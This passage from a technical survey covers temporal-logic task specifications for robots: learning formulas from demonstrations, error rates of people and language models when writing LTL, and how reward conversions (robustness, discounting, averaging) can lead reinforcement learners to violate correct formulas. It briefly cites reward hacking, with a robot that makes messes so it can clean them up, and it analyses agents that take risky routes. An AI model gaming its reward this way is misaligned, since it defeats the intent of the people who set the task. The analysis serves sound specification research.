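B lets the robot charge while wet, so it isn't a stricter version of A, and the preference for tight formulas has made the learned rule too permissive. This can happen whenever two formulas overlap without one containing the other. If the hypothesis class also included "A and B", that formula would score at least as well as either part, because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that among nested formulas satisfied by the same demonstrations, the tightest wins. The learner would then keep the drying rule and add a pointless visit to brown, which is a much safer mistake. But the gridworld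 grammar, which has 930 candidates, can't join two such rules.

In the actual gridworld experiment, the program returned the drying rule, so either some of the five demonstrations skipped brown, or random actions satisfied "visit brown" at least as often as they satisfied the drying rule.

### Bayesian specification inference

Shah and colleagues developed Bayesian specification inference in 2018 and published the fullest version in 2023. The method returns probabilities over formulas instead of a single formula, so a user can see when several remain plausible. Every formula follows their three-part template and joins all its requirements with "and".

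| Kind | Form | Example from setting a table |
|---|---|---|
| always | G τ | keep both wrists away from the centrepiece |
| eventually | π ⇒ F ω | if the menu includes dessert, place the dessert spoon |
| order | π₁ ⇒ (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | don't place the small plate until the large one is in place |

Here τ is a condition to maintain, ω means a subtask is complete, and π means the subtask was required at the start. The learner only has to select which requirements to include.

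For the order of the subtasks, Shah and colleagues tried three priors:

- Prior 1 puts all subtasks in a single sequence, with every sequence equally likely.
- Prior 2 shuffles the subtasks and then cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. Order matters within a piece but not between pieces.
- Prior 3 builds trees, in which a subtask has to come before everything below it. Each new subtask either starts a tree or joins an existing one, and larger trees are more likely to attract it.

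The likelihood, meaning the probability of a demonstration given a formula, depends on the number of requirements in the formula. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, one with n₁ requirements and one with n₂, it is 2^(n₁ − n₂) times as probable under the first as under the second, so each extra requirement it satisfies doubles its probability. Shah and colleagues point out that this matches the maximum-entropy rule if the demonstrator almost always succeeds and random behaviour satisfies each requirement half the time, independently of the others.

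Requirements about order are not independent, though. A fixed sequence of four subtasks contains six pairwise orderings, so the likelihood puts the probability of it occurring by chance at 1 in 64, but the probability is 1 in 24 if the four subtasks are in random order. For five subtasks, the figures are 1 in 1,024 and 1 in 120, so the method overstates the evidence for long sequences.

The method also strongly favours including any "always" or "eventually" requirement that the demonstrations happen to satisfy. The prior probability of 0.8 favours inclusion by 4 to 1, and five demonstrations multiply this by 2⁵, giving 128 to 1. The method therefore prefers longer formulas to shorter ones. This makes sense if demonstrations vary in everything that doesn't matter, because one of them will then soon break any accidental regularity.

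#### Simulated navigation

In the first experiments, a simulated agent had to avoid threats and visit certain points. The threats moved to random positions for each demonstration, which is the kind of variation the method needs. When the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, the likelihood that counts requirements did better than one that checks only whether a demonstration fits, which tended to favour short, uninformative formulas. With prior 2, the method recovered the exact specification after enough demonstrations, but with prior 3 it still hadn't after 30.

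In a second task, three of the five points had an order and two didn't. With ten or more demonstrations, the correct formula was among the five most probable under both priors. Prior 1 couldn't have found it, because it allows only complete sequences. In a third task, the order didn't matter, and with ten or more demonstrations the correct formula came first under both priors. Inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. A competing program, TempLogIn, was still searching for formulas with five or ten parts after 24 hours.

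#### Setting a dinner table

Six people then provided 71 demonstrations of setting a real table, with up to eight pieces depending on the food. The correct specification had 12 requirements: one to stay away from the centrepiece, eight to place each of the pieces if needed, and three to put down the large plate before the small plate and both before the bowl. With prior 2, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With prior 3 and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon.

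Nobody had asked for the habit, and in four of the 71 demonstrations the person didn't follow it. Shah and colleagues say their penalty for one violation is large enough to cancel the support of four demonstrations that satisfy the formula. By that measure, the four exceptions cancelled 16 of the 67 demonstrations that followed the habit, leaving 51 in its favour.

The effects of a prior can be hard to predict even when it is fully written down. Shah and colleagues attribute the extra orderings to prior 3's bias towards longer chains, but the procedure they published, with the settings they list, has the opposite bias. For five subtasks, prior 2 produces about five of the ten possible pairwise orderings on average, and prior 3 produces fewer than two. Either the program differed from the printed version or the extra orderings have another cause.

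They also report that the learned formulas were more than 90% similar to the correct ones. Similarity here means the number of requirements that appear in both formulas divided by the number that appear in either. A formula that left out only the centrepiece rule would score 11 out of 12, or 92%, but would let the robot knock the centrepiece over.

#### Judging air-combat exercises

The last experiment used 24 simulated air-combat missions. An expert had judged whether each mission achieved three objectives. Shah and colleagues compared their formulas with neural networks, the best of which was a transformer. The table gives F1 scores after training on both successful and failed missions, followed by the share of failed missions detected after training on successful ones only. The formulas use prior 2.

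| Objective | Transformer, F1 | Formula, F1 | Failures detected by transformer | Failures detected by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain air superiority | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0% | 63% |
| Destroy the target | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0% | 100% |
| Lose at most 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0% | 63% |

The transformer did better on two of the three objectives when it had examples of failure. Without them, it labelled every mission a success. The formula method's preference for tight descriptions gave it a basis for rejecting some missions, but its overall score for air superiority in that test was lower than the transformer's, at 0.44 against 0.50.

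The third objective, keeping losses below 25%, is a good test of what the method adds because it was already one of the available propositions. After learning from all 24 missions, the program returned that requirement and five more. The strike aircraft had to avoid being fired on, avoid being shot down, reach the target phase and release their weapons, and the friendly side had to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements about weapons and enemy losses were unnecessary, and explain that these events often accompanied success. If every friendly aircraft turned back at the start, the mission would meet the objective but fail the formula. Even so, the formula's F1 score on the 24 missions was 0.959. The data included failures, but evidently too few missions that kept losses low without these other events.

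### Searching for the shortest formula

The other common preference is for short formulas. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) use a solver to find the smallest formula that separates good runs from bad ones, trying one size at a time. Size is the number of distinct parts, so "¬yellow U brown" has size 4: "yellow", "¬yellow", "brown" and the whole formula.

Suppose a robot starts in water and has to dry off before charging. The examples are:

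- good: blue, brown, yellow
- good: blue, plain, brown, yellow
- bad: blue, yellow, brown

The intended rule, "¬yellow U brown", separates the good runs from the bad ones, but it has size 4 and the search stops at size 3. No formula of size 2 works, but at least two of size 3 do. One is X ¬yellow, which means "the second step isn't yellow". Another is F G yellow, which for a finite run means "the run ends on yellow". Both accept the run "blue, plain, yellow", in which the robot charges while wet. Marking that run as bad eliminates both formulas, and the search moves on to size 4, where the intended rule fits.

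Neider and Gavran mention ties like this. Their method doesn't rank different formulas of the smallest size, though a user can have it produce more formulas that fit. It also slows down as the number of example runs grows, and it often timed out with more than about 2,000. A faster version finds formulas for small groups of examples and combines them in a decision tree. Its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average, so it sacrifices some brevity to finish in time.

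Given only good runs, this search would always return "true", so *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* instead looks for a formula that is as tight as possible within a size limit. The limit determines how much the formula generalises. A low limit gives a formula close to "true", and a high enough limit gives one that just lists the demonstrations.

Ties remain here too. Given the single run "blue, brown, yellow" and a limit of 2, three formulas are equally acceptable: "the first step is blue", "the second step is brown" and "yellow at some point". None is tighter than another, because each accepts runs that the others reject. The method may return any of them, though only the last describes a task anyone is likely to want.

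### Is a shorter formula more likely to be right?

Neider and Gavran prefer short formulas because people find them easier to understand. Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*, add that short formulas tend to generalise well. These are good reasons to avoid a formula that merely lists examples, but weaker reasons to think that the shorter of two formulas that both generalise is the one the person meant.

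The length of a formula depends on the language. Roy and colleagues compare LTL with the Property Specification Language (PSL), an industrial standard that adds regular expressions, a notation for repeating patterns. Suppose a learner has to distinguish a signal that stays on for 20 steps before its first gap from one that stays on for 21. A PSL formula with five parts can do this by checking whether the number of steps is even. An LTL formula needs at least 20 parts, and this minimum grows if the signal stays on longer. Under a prior that halves with each part, this distinction is at least 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times less likely in LTL than in PSL, although the behaviour is the same.

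In the experiments, the choice of language mattered less often than this example suggests. The PSL learner found a smaller formula than the LTL learner on 52 of 1,607 sets of examples. But most of the 1,607 sets came from standard LTL patterns, so LTL was bound to describe them briefly.

A designer can change the lengths of formulas by naming things, without changing the logic. Counting each operator and each literal as one, the drying rule H((¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow) has length 6, and "P brown" has length 2. A prior that halves with each symbol favours "P brown" by 16 to 1. If the designer adds a detector for "wet", the drying rule becomes H(wet ⇒ ¬yellow), with length 4, and the odds against it fall to 4 to 1, even though the person wants the same rule as before.

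People's rules also tend to have exceptions, which make the formula longer. "Never on red" has length 2. "Never on red except to rescue someone", or H(red ⇒ rescue), has length 4, so the same prior makes it four times less likely. The maximum-entropy rule also penalizes the exception, because a rule with an exception accepts more runs. Suppose the random satisfaction rate is 0.10 for the strict rule and 0.11 for the rule with the exception. After 20 demonstrations without a rescue, the evidence favors the strict rule by 6.7 to 1, and including the prior raises this to 27 to 1.

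A single rescue among the 20 demonstrations would reverse this. The rule with the exception would then lead by 71 to 1 on the evidence alone and by 18 to 1 after including the prior. So the learner can pick up an exception if it sees one. But people are unlikely to demonstrate emergencies, and a robot that has learned the strict rule will not rescue the person from the lava.

### Errors in the model of the demonstrator

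The maximum-entropy rule assumes that demonstrators act randomly except in completing the task, but real people also hurry. Suppose a brown tile lies on the shortest route to the charger, and every demonstrator crosses it to save time. A random agent rarely takes that route, so the crossings count as evidence for "visit brown" under the rule. They would not under Chou and colleagues' method, because the demonstrators didn't go out of their way. But that method would lead to a wrong conclusion if a demonstrator took a detour out of habit.

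The rule also depends on recording length, because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define the random satisfaction rate for runs of a fixed length. Suppose each random step independently has a 1 in 20 chance of putting the robot on red and the same chance of putting it on brown, and that five demonstrators all avoid red and visit brown.

| Length of run | Random rate of "never red" | Random rate of "visit brown" | Odds |
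|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7 to 1 for "visit brown" |
| 50 steps | 0.08 | 0.92 | about 250,000 to 1 for "never red" |

The demonstrators could have done the same thing in both cases and then stood still on a plain tile until the recording stopped. The recording length, which an engineer might have chosen for convenience, would then have determined which rule the robot learned.

IRL has these problems too. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same model of the demonstrator, with weighted features in place of the formula. Suppose one feature is "visited brown at least once", and five out of six demonstrators visit brown while random agents do so 10% of the time. The learner will multiply the odds of visiting brown by 45, from 1:9 to 5:1. The formula learner calculates the same factor, exp(λ), but uses it only to compare "visit brown" with other formulas and then discards it.

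Keeping the number helps when the habit conflicts with something else. The IRL agent can skip brown if the detour would lose more reward than visiting brown would add, but a robot that has learned "visit brown" as a formula can't. IRL can also include a penalty for each step, so the learner can attribute the route across the brown tile to the demonstrators' hurry without giving brown any value. The maximum-entropy rule for formulas can't represent this preference for shorter routes.

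If all six demonstrators visit brown, however, no finite weight makes the model predict that everyone will, so the weight grows until the program stops or a penalty on large weights limits it. The stopping point or penalty then determines how much the robot will give up to visit brown. It therefore acts as a prior, though few users would think of it as one.

IRL's assumptions are therefore more flexible than those of the formula learners, but they are no better founded, and their effects are often harder to work out. With a formula learner, an engineer can estimate how often random behavior would satisfy "visit brown" and the drying rule before anyone records a demonstration. The engineer can then see that "visit brown" would beat the drying rule by 3,125 to 1, and ask several of the demonstrators to keep the robot dry and avoid the brown tile.

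## How often do people and language models write a formula that says something else?

People write some formulas themselves rather than having a system learn them from demonstrations. They wrote the obstacle and goal formulas for the robots of Puranic and colleagues, and the charging robot had its rule about lava before it saw any demonstrations. Someone who spots a fault in a learned formula may also want to add a condition to it, or give the learner a formula as feedback. In all these cases, the writer has to know what the operators mean. In a test of tricky questions, researchers who had encountered LTL before got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. The best language model in a 2026 test got about one in six wrong.

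### Tests of students and researchers

Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research colloquium. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed it.

The researchers ran four rounds of questions over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for each other and answered them. The later rounds reused the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings, rewritten to be about a panel of coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. Others gave a formula and asked what it meant in English.

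| Round | Participants | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

In every round, people made mistakes about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. The error rate for reading may be too low, though, because someone can turn "red U green" into "red is on until green is on" without knowing what the formula means. The later rounds therefore also included questions about whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

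The researchers picked questions that had caused trouble before, so these rates don't show how often people get an average formula wrong. Each expert wrote only two formulas, so the 28% comes from 58 answers. In round 2, 18 of the wrong formulas were right for another sensible reading of the English. For example, "blue will turn on" might or might not imply that blue is off now. Without those 18, the error rate would still be about 41%. On the other hand, the formulas were short, and real tasks usually need longer ones.

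### A forgotten "always" and two wrong readings of "until"

Suppose the charging robot knows only "never on red, and on yellow at some point", and someone wants to add the future-tense drying rule, G(blue ⇒ (¬yellow U brown)). The commonest mistake in the writing test was to leave out an "always", which here gives

blue ⇒ (¬yellow U brown).

This formula has no operator in front, so it applies only to the first step. The run plain, blue, yellow satisfies it because the first step isn't blue, even though the robot charges while wet. Adding this repair to the old formula with "and" rules out new runs only when the robot starts in the water. People usually leave out the "always" in English because "if you're wet, dry off first" is plainly a standing rule.

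A second mistake is to think that "until" doesn't require its second part. Someone who believes this expects the run plain, plain, plain to satisfy "¬yellow U brown", although the robot never reaches brown. They would also wrongly expect the future-tense drying rule to accept a robot that charges while dry and then stops in the water. When describing formulas, half of the students in round 2 made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 in round 4 and two of the researchers.

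The third mistake is to think that "p until q" requires p to stop being true once q is true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, use two English sentences to show where the confusion comes from. If a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, we expect the motor to stop there. If a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it may stay a while longer. LTL's "until" has only the second meaning. The formula "motor U destination" is therefore satisfied by a run in which the motor is on for two steps, on when the robot arrives, and on afterwards. To require the motor to be off on arrival, the writer needs "motor U (destination ∧ ¬motor)".

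The table adds up how often each mistake turned up in rounds 2 to 4.

| Mistake | Writing a formula (398 answers) | Describing one (427) | Judging a trace (728) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always" left out or added | 64 | 22 | 4 |
| "until" without its second part | 2 | 34 | 40 |
| "until" that stops its first part | 0 | 21 | 11 |

The low numbers for "until" in the first column don't mean that writers understood it, because Greenman and colleagues saw many other misuses. These often had an extra operator, such as "G red U ¬red" for a light that stays on and then goes off. They call this formula unsatisfiable, but by the definition in their appendix, any run that starts with the light off satisfies it, because the second part is already true and the first part never has to hold.

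Experts had particular trouble with "exactly once". The formula ¬brown U (brown ∧ X G ¬brown) correctly requires a robot to visit brown exactly once, because it rules out earlier visits as well as later ones. It is easy to write F(brown ∧ X G ¬brown) instead, which means "at some point the robot is on brown, and from the next step on it never is". The run brown, plain, brown, plain satisfies this second formula, because the robot never returns to brown after the second visit. The writer has wrongly assumed that "eventually" (F) picks out the first visit. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made the same assumption, which also appears in a published robotics paper.

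Most of these mistakes make a formula too permissive. Leaving out "always", expecting "until" to stop something and expecting "eventually" to find the first occasion all let through runs the writer meant to exclude. Only the belief that "until" doesn't require its second part to happen tends to make a formula too strict.

### One formula, two meanings

A writer who understands every operator can still go wrong over whether runs end. LTL uses the same symbols for finite and infinite traces, but some formulas change their meaning. One example is

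G(red ⇒ X(¬red ∧ X red)),

which says that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. A light that alternates between on and off for ever satisfies it. If the trace stops after any number of steps, the same light fails, because the last time it comes on, no later step has it on again. On finite traces, the only lights that satisfy the formula are those that never come on at all. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up to the 2022 study, collected seven answers that missed this.

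The follow-up also tested whether people knew which laws of the logic still hold when traces are finite. On infinite traces, "not next yellow" and "next not yellow" are equivalent, but they differ at the last step of a finite trace. Because no step follows it, "next yellow" and "next not yellow" are both false there, which makes "not next yellow" true.

Another pair of formulas matters more for learning from demonstrations. On an infinite trace, G F yellow means that the robot keeps returning to yellow, while F G yellow means that it eventually reaches yellow and stays there. On a finite trace, both mean only that the run ends on yellow. Demonstrations are finite, so no number of them can help a finite-trace learner choose between the two. Suppose yellow marks a charger, and someone gives the learned formula to a planner for endless tasks such as patrolling. G F yellow then produces a robot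 that keeps coming back to charge, while F G yellow produces one that eventually parks on the charger forever. The formula doesn't show whether its writer had finite or infinite traces in mind.

In the follow-up, 24 people connected with a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logic got 34% of their formulas wrong. Two groups of students on a course about this logic got 21% and 25% wrong. A third group, studying embedded systems, got 66% wrong before a lecture on LTL and 63% wrong on a harder test afterwards. The symposium figure may be high partly because many of those people were in a hurry and only 11 said they knew the finite-trace version well. The test also asked for each formula in both versions, so one misunderstanding could count twice.

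### 450 formulas from six language models

Most people who need a formula today would probably ask a language model for it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, giving each model every requirement five times in separate sessions. The prompt contained two worked examples. The models had to choose the propositions as well as write the formula, and the researchers judged all 450 results by hand.

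On the first try, the models wrote a correct formula for between 63% (GPT 5-mini) and 83% (GPT 5.2) of the requirements. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 75%. With five tries, the models wrote at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but that only helps a user who can tell which formula is correct.

Two requirements, numbers 6 and 8, account for about two fifths of the failures. Newcomb and Ochoa had rated number 6 as only medium in difficulty, but the models got it right in 5 of 30 attempts. The models got number 10, which was rated "hard", right every time because its wording closely follows the structure of an "until" formula.

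Requirement 6 says that manual override is allowed except during two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) ⇒ X p),

where a means that automatic mode is selected, e and h mean that EMCON and HERO are active, and p means that manual override is permitted. The formula looks right, as it mentions everything in the requirement. But an "if … then" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. During EMCON, e is true, so the first part is false and the formula holds whether the system permits the override or not. The one thing that the requirement forbids satisfies the formula.

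The prohibition needs the implication to run the other way:

G(p ⇒ (¬e ∧ ¬h)).

If the system permits the override, then neither condition is active. The original formula captures "allowed" and loses "except".

The "next" in GPT 5-mini's formula causes another problem. Suppose the system is in automatic mode with neither condition active, and EMCON begins one step later. The first part of the formula was true at the earlier step, so the system must permit the override at the next step, during EMCON. A controller that satisfied this formula would sometimes have to violate the requirement.

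Requirement 8 also has two parts: only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. The models often wrote only one of these parts. In both requirements the English is short and a person would find it easy, so neither length nor apparent simplicity is a good guide to which translations need checking.

Agreement between attempts isn't a good guide to correctness either. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it found several correct ways to write the same thing. A user may also share the model's mistake. Prasad, Austen and colleagues warn in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* that language models may have absorbed the same misconceptions as people. Someone who wrongly thinks "until" makes the motor stop would accept "motor U destination" from a model.

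### Are the errors in the propositions or in the logic?

Newcomb and Ochoa counted nine kinds of error. The last column of the table shows roughly which part of the work each error belongs to, and isn't part of their analysis.

| Error | Count | Part |
|---|---|---|
| content of the requirement missing | 32 | either |
| badly formed proposition | 29 | propositions |
| formula can be true under violating conditions | 23 | logic |
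| temporal operator missing | 18 | logic |
| proposition defined but never used | 12 | propositions |
| proposition written in the negative | 8 | propositions |
| implication that the requirement doesn't contain | 7 | logic |
| operator used wrongly | 6 | logic |
| invalid syntax | 2 | logic |

Of the 137 entries, 49 concern the propositions, 56 concern the logic, and 32 could be either. These counts aren't shares of the wrong formulas, because the categories overlap. There are only about 115 wrong formulas, and a formula like the one for requirement 6 could belong in more than one row.

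Some of the 49 are less serious than they sound. An unused proposition does no harm, and a formula with a negative proposition can still have the intended meaning. The badly formed ones are a bigger problem. Models often packed several events into one proposition, so no formula could refer to them separately. They also tended to define "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two propositions instead of negating one. The logic then allows both to be true at once, and a robot would need two detectors that might disagree.

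Other experiments measure errors in the logic and errors in the propositions separately, and their results differ on which is worse. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, replaced the propositions with placeholders, so that "you have an apple until you eat it" became "prop1 until prop2". A small model trained for the task then got the logic right 100% of the time on all three datasets. In this test, nearly all the difficulty was in matching the placeholders to facts in a simulated world. The best language model matched every proposition in a sentence 69% of the time in a search-and-rescue world, but only 13% of the time in a warehouse with 80 kinds of object.

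But those sentences came from only 43 templates, and the language models in the matching test are now old. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, randomly generated 897 different formulas with up to 80 symbols and described them in English. They tested newer models than Newcomb and Ochoa did. Even when given the propositions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 68% correctly and GPT-5.5 only 63%. After seeing a few examples, they translated 69% and 67% correctly. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested.

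Random formulas are stranger than anything a person is likely to want, so that rate is probably too high for ordinary tasks. The English was also unreliable. Other language models had been told to paraphrase it without changing the exact meaning, but people later had to rewrite 29% of the paraphrases. The rewriting raised the average score by about ten percentage points, so part of the apparent failure was in the questions.

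When Bayat and colleagues turned the placeholders into instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7's success fell to 48%. Having to match words to propositions probably explains much of the drop, but the set of formulas was also different and another model had reworded the instructions.

The logic again seems to be the main problem on more realistic material. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 56 security requirements, such as when a user has to log in again, and let the models choose the propositions. The most common error was a temporal operator that covered the wrong part of the formula. An example from the gridworld would be confusing G(blue ⇒ X brown), which applies every time the robot is in water, with (G blue) ⇒ X brown, which applies only if the robot is in water for the whole run. The models were also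 worse with past operators than with future ones, which is a problem for rules like "don't charge if you have been in the water and haven't dried off since". They did much better when the task was presented as completing a Python program.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the success rates are probably out of date. The way errors divide between propositions and logic may hold for longer, because it depends on the task. Short formulas about a cluttered world go wrong mainly in the propositions, while long or nested ones also go wrong in the logic.

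The two kinds of error matter differently to the argument about relocation. Badly chosen propositions are a relocated problem, because reward functions also depend on someone's choice of features. A forgotten "always" or a reversed implication has no direct equivalent in a list of weights, so it is an extra source of error that has to be compared with the badly chosen weights that the logic replaces. We can't tell from the counts which source is larger, because nobody in these studies asked the same people or models to write reward functions for the same requirements.

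The logical errors are at least visible in the formula itself. A reader or a program can find GPT 5-mini's reversed implication by comparing its formula with the requirement, whereas a faulty colour sensor doesn't change the formula. If nobody finds the error, the later steps won't correct it, because they would follow a wrong formula as exactly as a right one. In the experiment with coloured regions, the program built a controller for 97% of the correctly translated instructions it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

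## Does the agent optimise the formula or a number computed from it?

A reinforcement learner maximises rewards, so someone has to convert the formula into numbers. If those numbers rank behaviour differently from the formula, an agent given a correct formula can still learn to violate it. Researchers mostly either measure by how much a run satisfies the formula, or reward the agent for reaching certain states of an automaton built from the formula.

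### Robustness as a reward

STL's robustness is a natural choice of reward because it is already a number. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and the work of Li and colleagues both use the standard rules for computing it, which start with the margin of each basic inequality. If a car has to stay at least 2 m from the car in front and is 2.5 m away, the margin is 0.5. The rules then combine the margins according to the formula's operators.

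| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A at any step |
| eventually A | the largest value of A at any step |

If the distances at three steps are 2.5, 2.1 and 3 m, the margins above 2 m are 0.5, 0.1 and 1 m. "Always at least 2 m" has a robustness of 0.1, the smallest margin, and "eventually at least 2 m" has a robustness of 1, the largest. The run satisfies a formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

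Suppose the formula is "always keep your distance and stay below the speed limit". Policies P and Q (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) both satisfy it, with these smallest margins:

| Policy | Distance margin | Speed margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, speed in m/s | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Q, speed in m/s | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P, speed in km/h | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.5 |
| Q, speed in km/h | 0.4 | 1.44 | 0.4 |

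An agent that maximises robustness chooses Q if the engineer records speed in metres per second and P if in kilometres per hour. The cars drive the same way in both cases, and the formula is true in both.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem. Its example combines engine revolutions per minute with road speed, and one can completely mask the other. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range, so that the units cancel. But someone has to choose the ranges, and that choice can change whether P or Q scores higher. With ranges of 10 m for distance and 20 m/s for speed, Q scores higher, at 0.02 against 0.015. If the distance range is 50 m instead, P scores higher, at 0.01 against 0.008.

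P and Q both satisfy the formula, so choosing either does no harm by its standard. Changing units multiplies a margin by a positive number, which never changes its sign. So if the agent's actions have predictable results and at least one run has positive robustness, the run with the highest robustness satisfies the formula whatever units are used.

That guarantee fails when results are uncertain and the agent maximises average robustness, as Li and colleagues' agents do. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1. Another satisfies it with a margin of 1 in nine runs out of ten and violates it by 0.5 in the tenth. The second policy averages 0.85, so the agent chooses it and violates the formula in 10% of runs, even though the first policy would always satisfy the formula.

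### No credit except for the worst part

A minimum depends only on the smallest value. If a car is 2 m too close and 1 m/s too fast, its robustness is −2. Slowing down by 2 m/s fixes the speeding but leaves the robustness at −2, so the agent gets no credit. "Always" takes a minimum over time, so it has the same effect. A robot arm that passes through four obstacles gets no credit for learning to avoid the three it entered less deeply.

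Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent concentrates on whatever is holding it back most. They also acknowledge that if one part of the formula is on a different scale from the rest, the agent may work only on that part and never improve the others.

Their 2016 paper proposed robustness rewards as an answer to reward hacking, such as the office robot making messes to clean them up. They first tested these rewards on a simulated three-joint arm. When the arm had to reach one goal while avoiding two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance-based reward did about as well as robustness. When it had to visit three goals in order, robustness did much better, and agents given a fixed reward for each event learned nothing useful. However, they judged every agent by its robustness, which favours agents trained on robustness.

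In the final test, a Baxter robot had to put a piece of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, and open its gripper at the right moment. With the robustness reward, it succeeded in all ten trials. With a hand-made reward, it never learned when to open the gripper, so it failed to learn the task. Li and colleagues had tuned the hand-made reward's three coefficients by hand. The robustness reward had no such coefficients, but they still had to choose a scale for the gripper's position, which ran from 0 to 100, so that it matched the other quantities.

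### How discounting makes an agent gamble

The other conversion uses an automaton that gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the task, which avoids comparing distances with speeds. But most reinforcement learners discount later rewards, so finishing sooner is worth more to them, while a formula such as "avoid red until you reach yellow" is satisfied however long the agent takes to reach yellow.

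Suppose a robot can take a slow route that always reaches the charger in 20 steps, or a fast one that reaches it in five steps 90% of the time and otherwise ends in lava. With a discount factor γ, the slow route is worth γ²⁰ and the fast one 0.9 × γ⁵.

| Discount factor | Slow route | Fast route | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.70 | fast route |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.86 | fast route |
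| 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.88 | slow route |

The formula forbids lava absolutely, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent accepts a 10% risk of entering it to save 15 steps. Converting the formula into a number reintroduces the trade-off that led to the IRL agent entering lava.

On this map, any discount factor above about 0.993 is safe. But *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no choice is safe on every map, even for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal". The proof uses one action that usually reaches the goal at once but sometimes fails permanently, and another that always reaches it eventually but may take very long. The designer has to choose the discount factor and rewards before knowing the transition probabilities, and for any choice, some probabilities make the wait long enough that the risky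 action earns more reward. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the agent's whole history, so adding memory doesn't help.

### Averages and endless tasks

The agent can instead maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. If an automaton gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has charged, any run in which the robot charges has a long-run average of 1, however late it charges, so the expected average equals the probability of charging. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for formulas that require reaching something or always avoiding something.

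Repeating tasks such as G F yellow (keep returning to yellow) are harder to turn into a reward. The obvious reward is 1 per visit. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make a rewarded visit every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of making a visit at every step and a 50% chance of never making any. The first always satisfies the formula and averages 0.1 per step. The second satisfies it half the time but averages 0.5, so an agent that maximises the average chooses it. Alur and colleagues prove that no automaton that reads only the labels can fix this for every environment, because an average always depends on how often the agent visits yellow, while the formula only requires it to keep returning.

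Hahn and colleagues found another error in a method that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014. The method used a Rabin automaton, which can list several alternative ways to succeed, and gave each alternative its own reward function. In the counterexample, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. It may settle in either neighbouring cell but must never enter the opposite corner. The action "go" moves it along its row or column at random, and "rest" keeps it where it is. Going once and then resting always works, but each reward function rewards only one of the two permitted neighbouring cells. If the robot lands in the other, it goes again and may enter the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, this lowers its chance of success from 100% to two thirds.

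Their repair uses a different kind of automaton, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single set of transitions that a successful run must take infinitely often. After each of these transitions, the training program has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending the run with a reward of 1. An agent that can keep taking these transitions forever is certain to receive the reward eventually, so taking them more often brings no advantage.

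A run that takes only a few of these transitions and then fails may also be rewarded by luck, which is why ζ has to be close to 1. With 20 such transitions before failure, the chance of an undeserved reward is 88% if ζ is 0.9, 18% if it is 0.99, and 0.2% if it is 0.9999. Hahn and colleagues prove that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise the threshold depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know.

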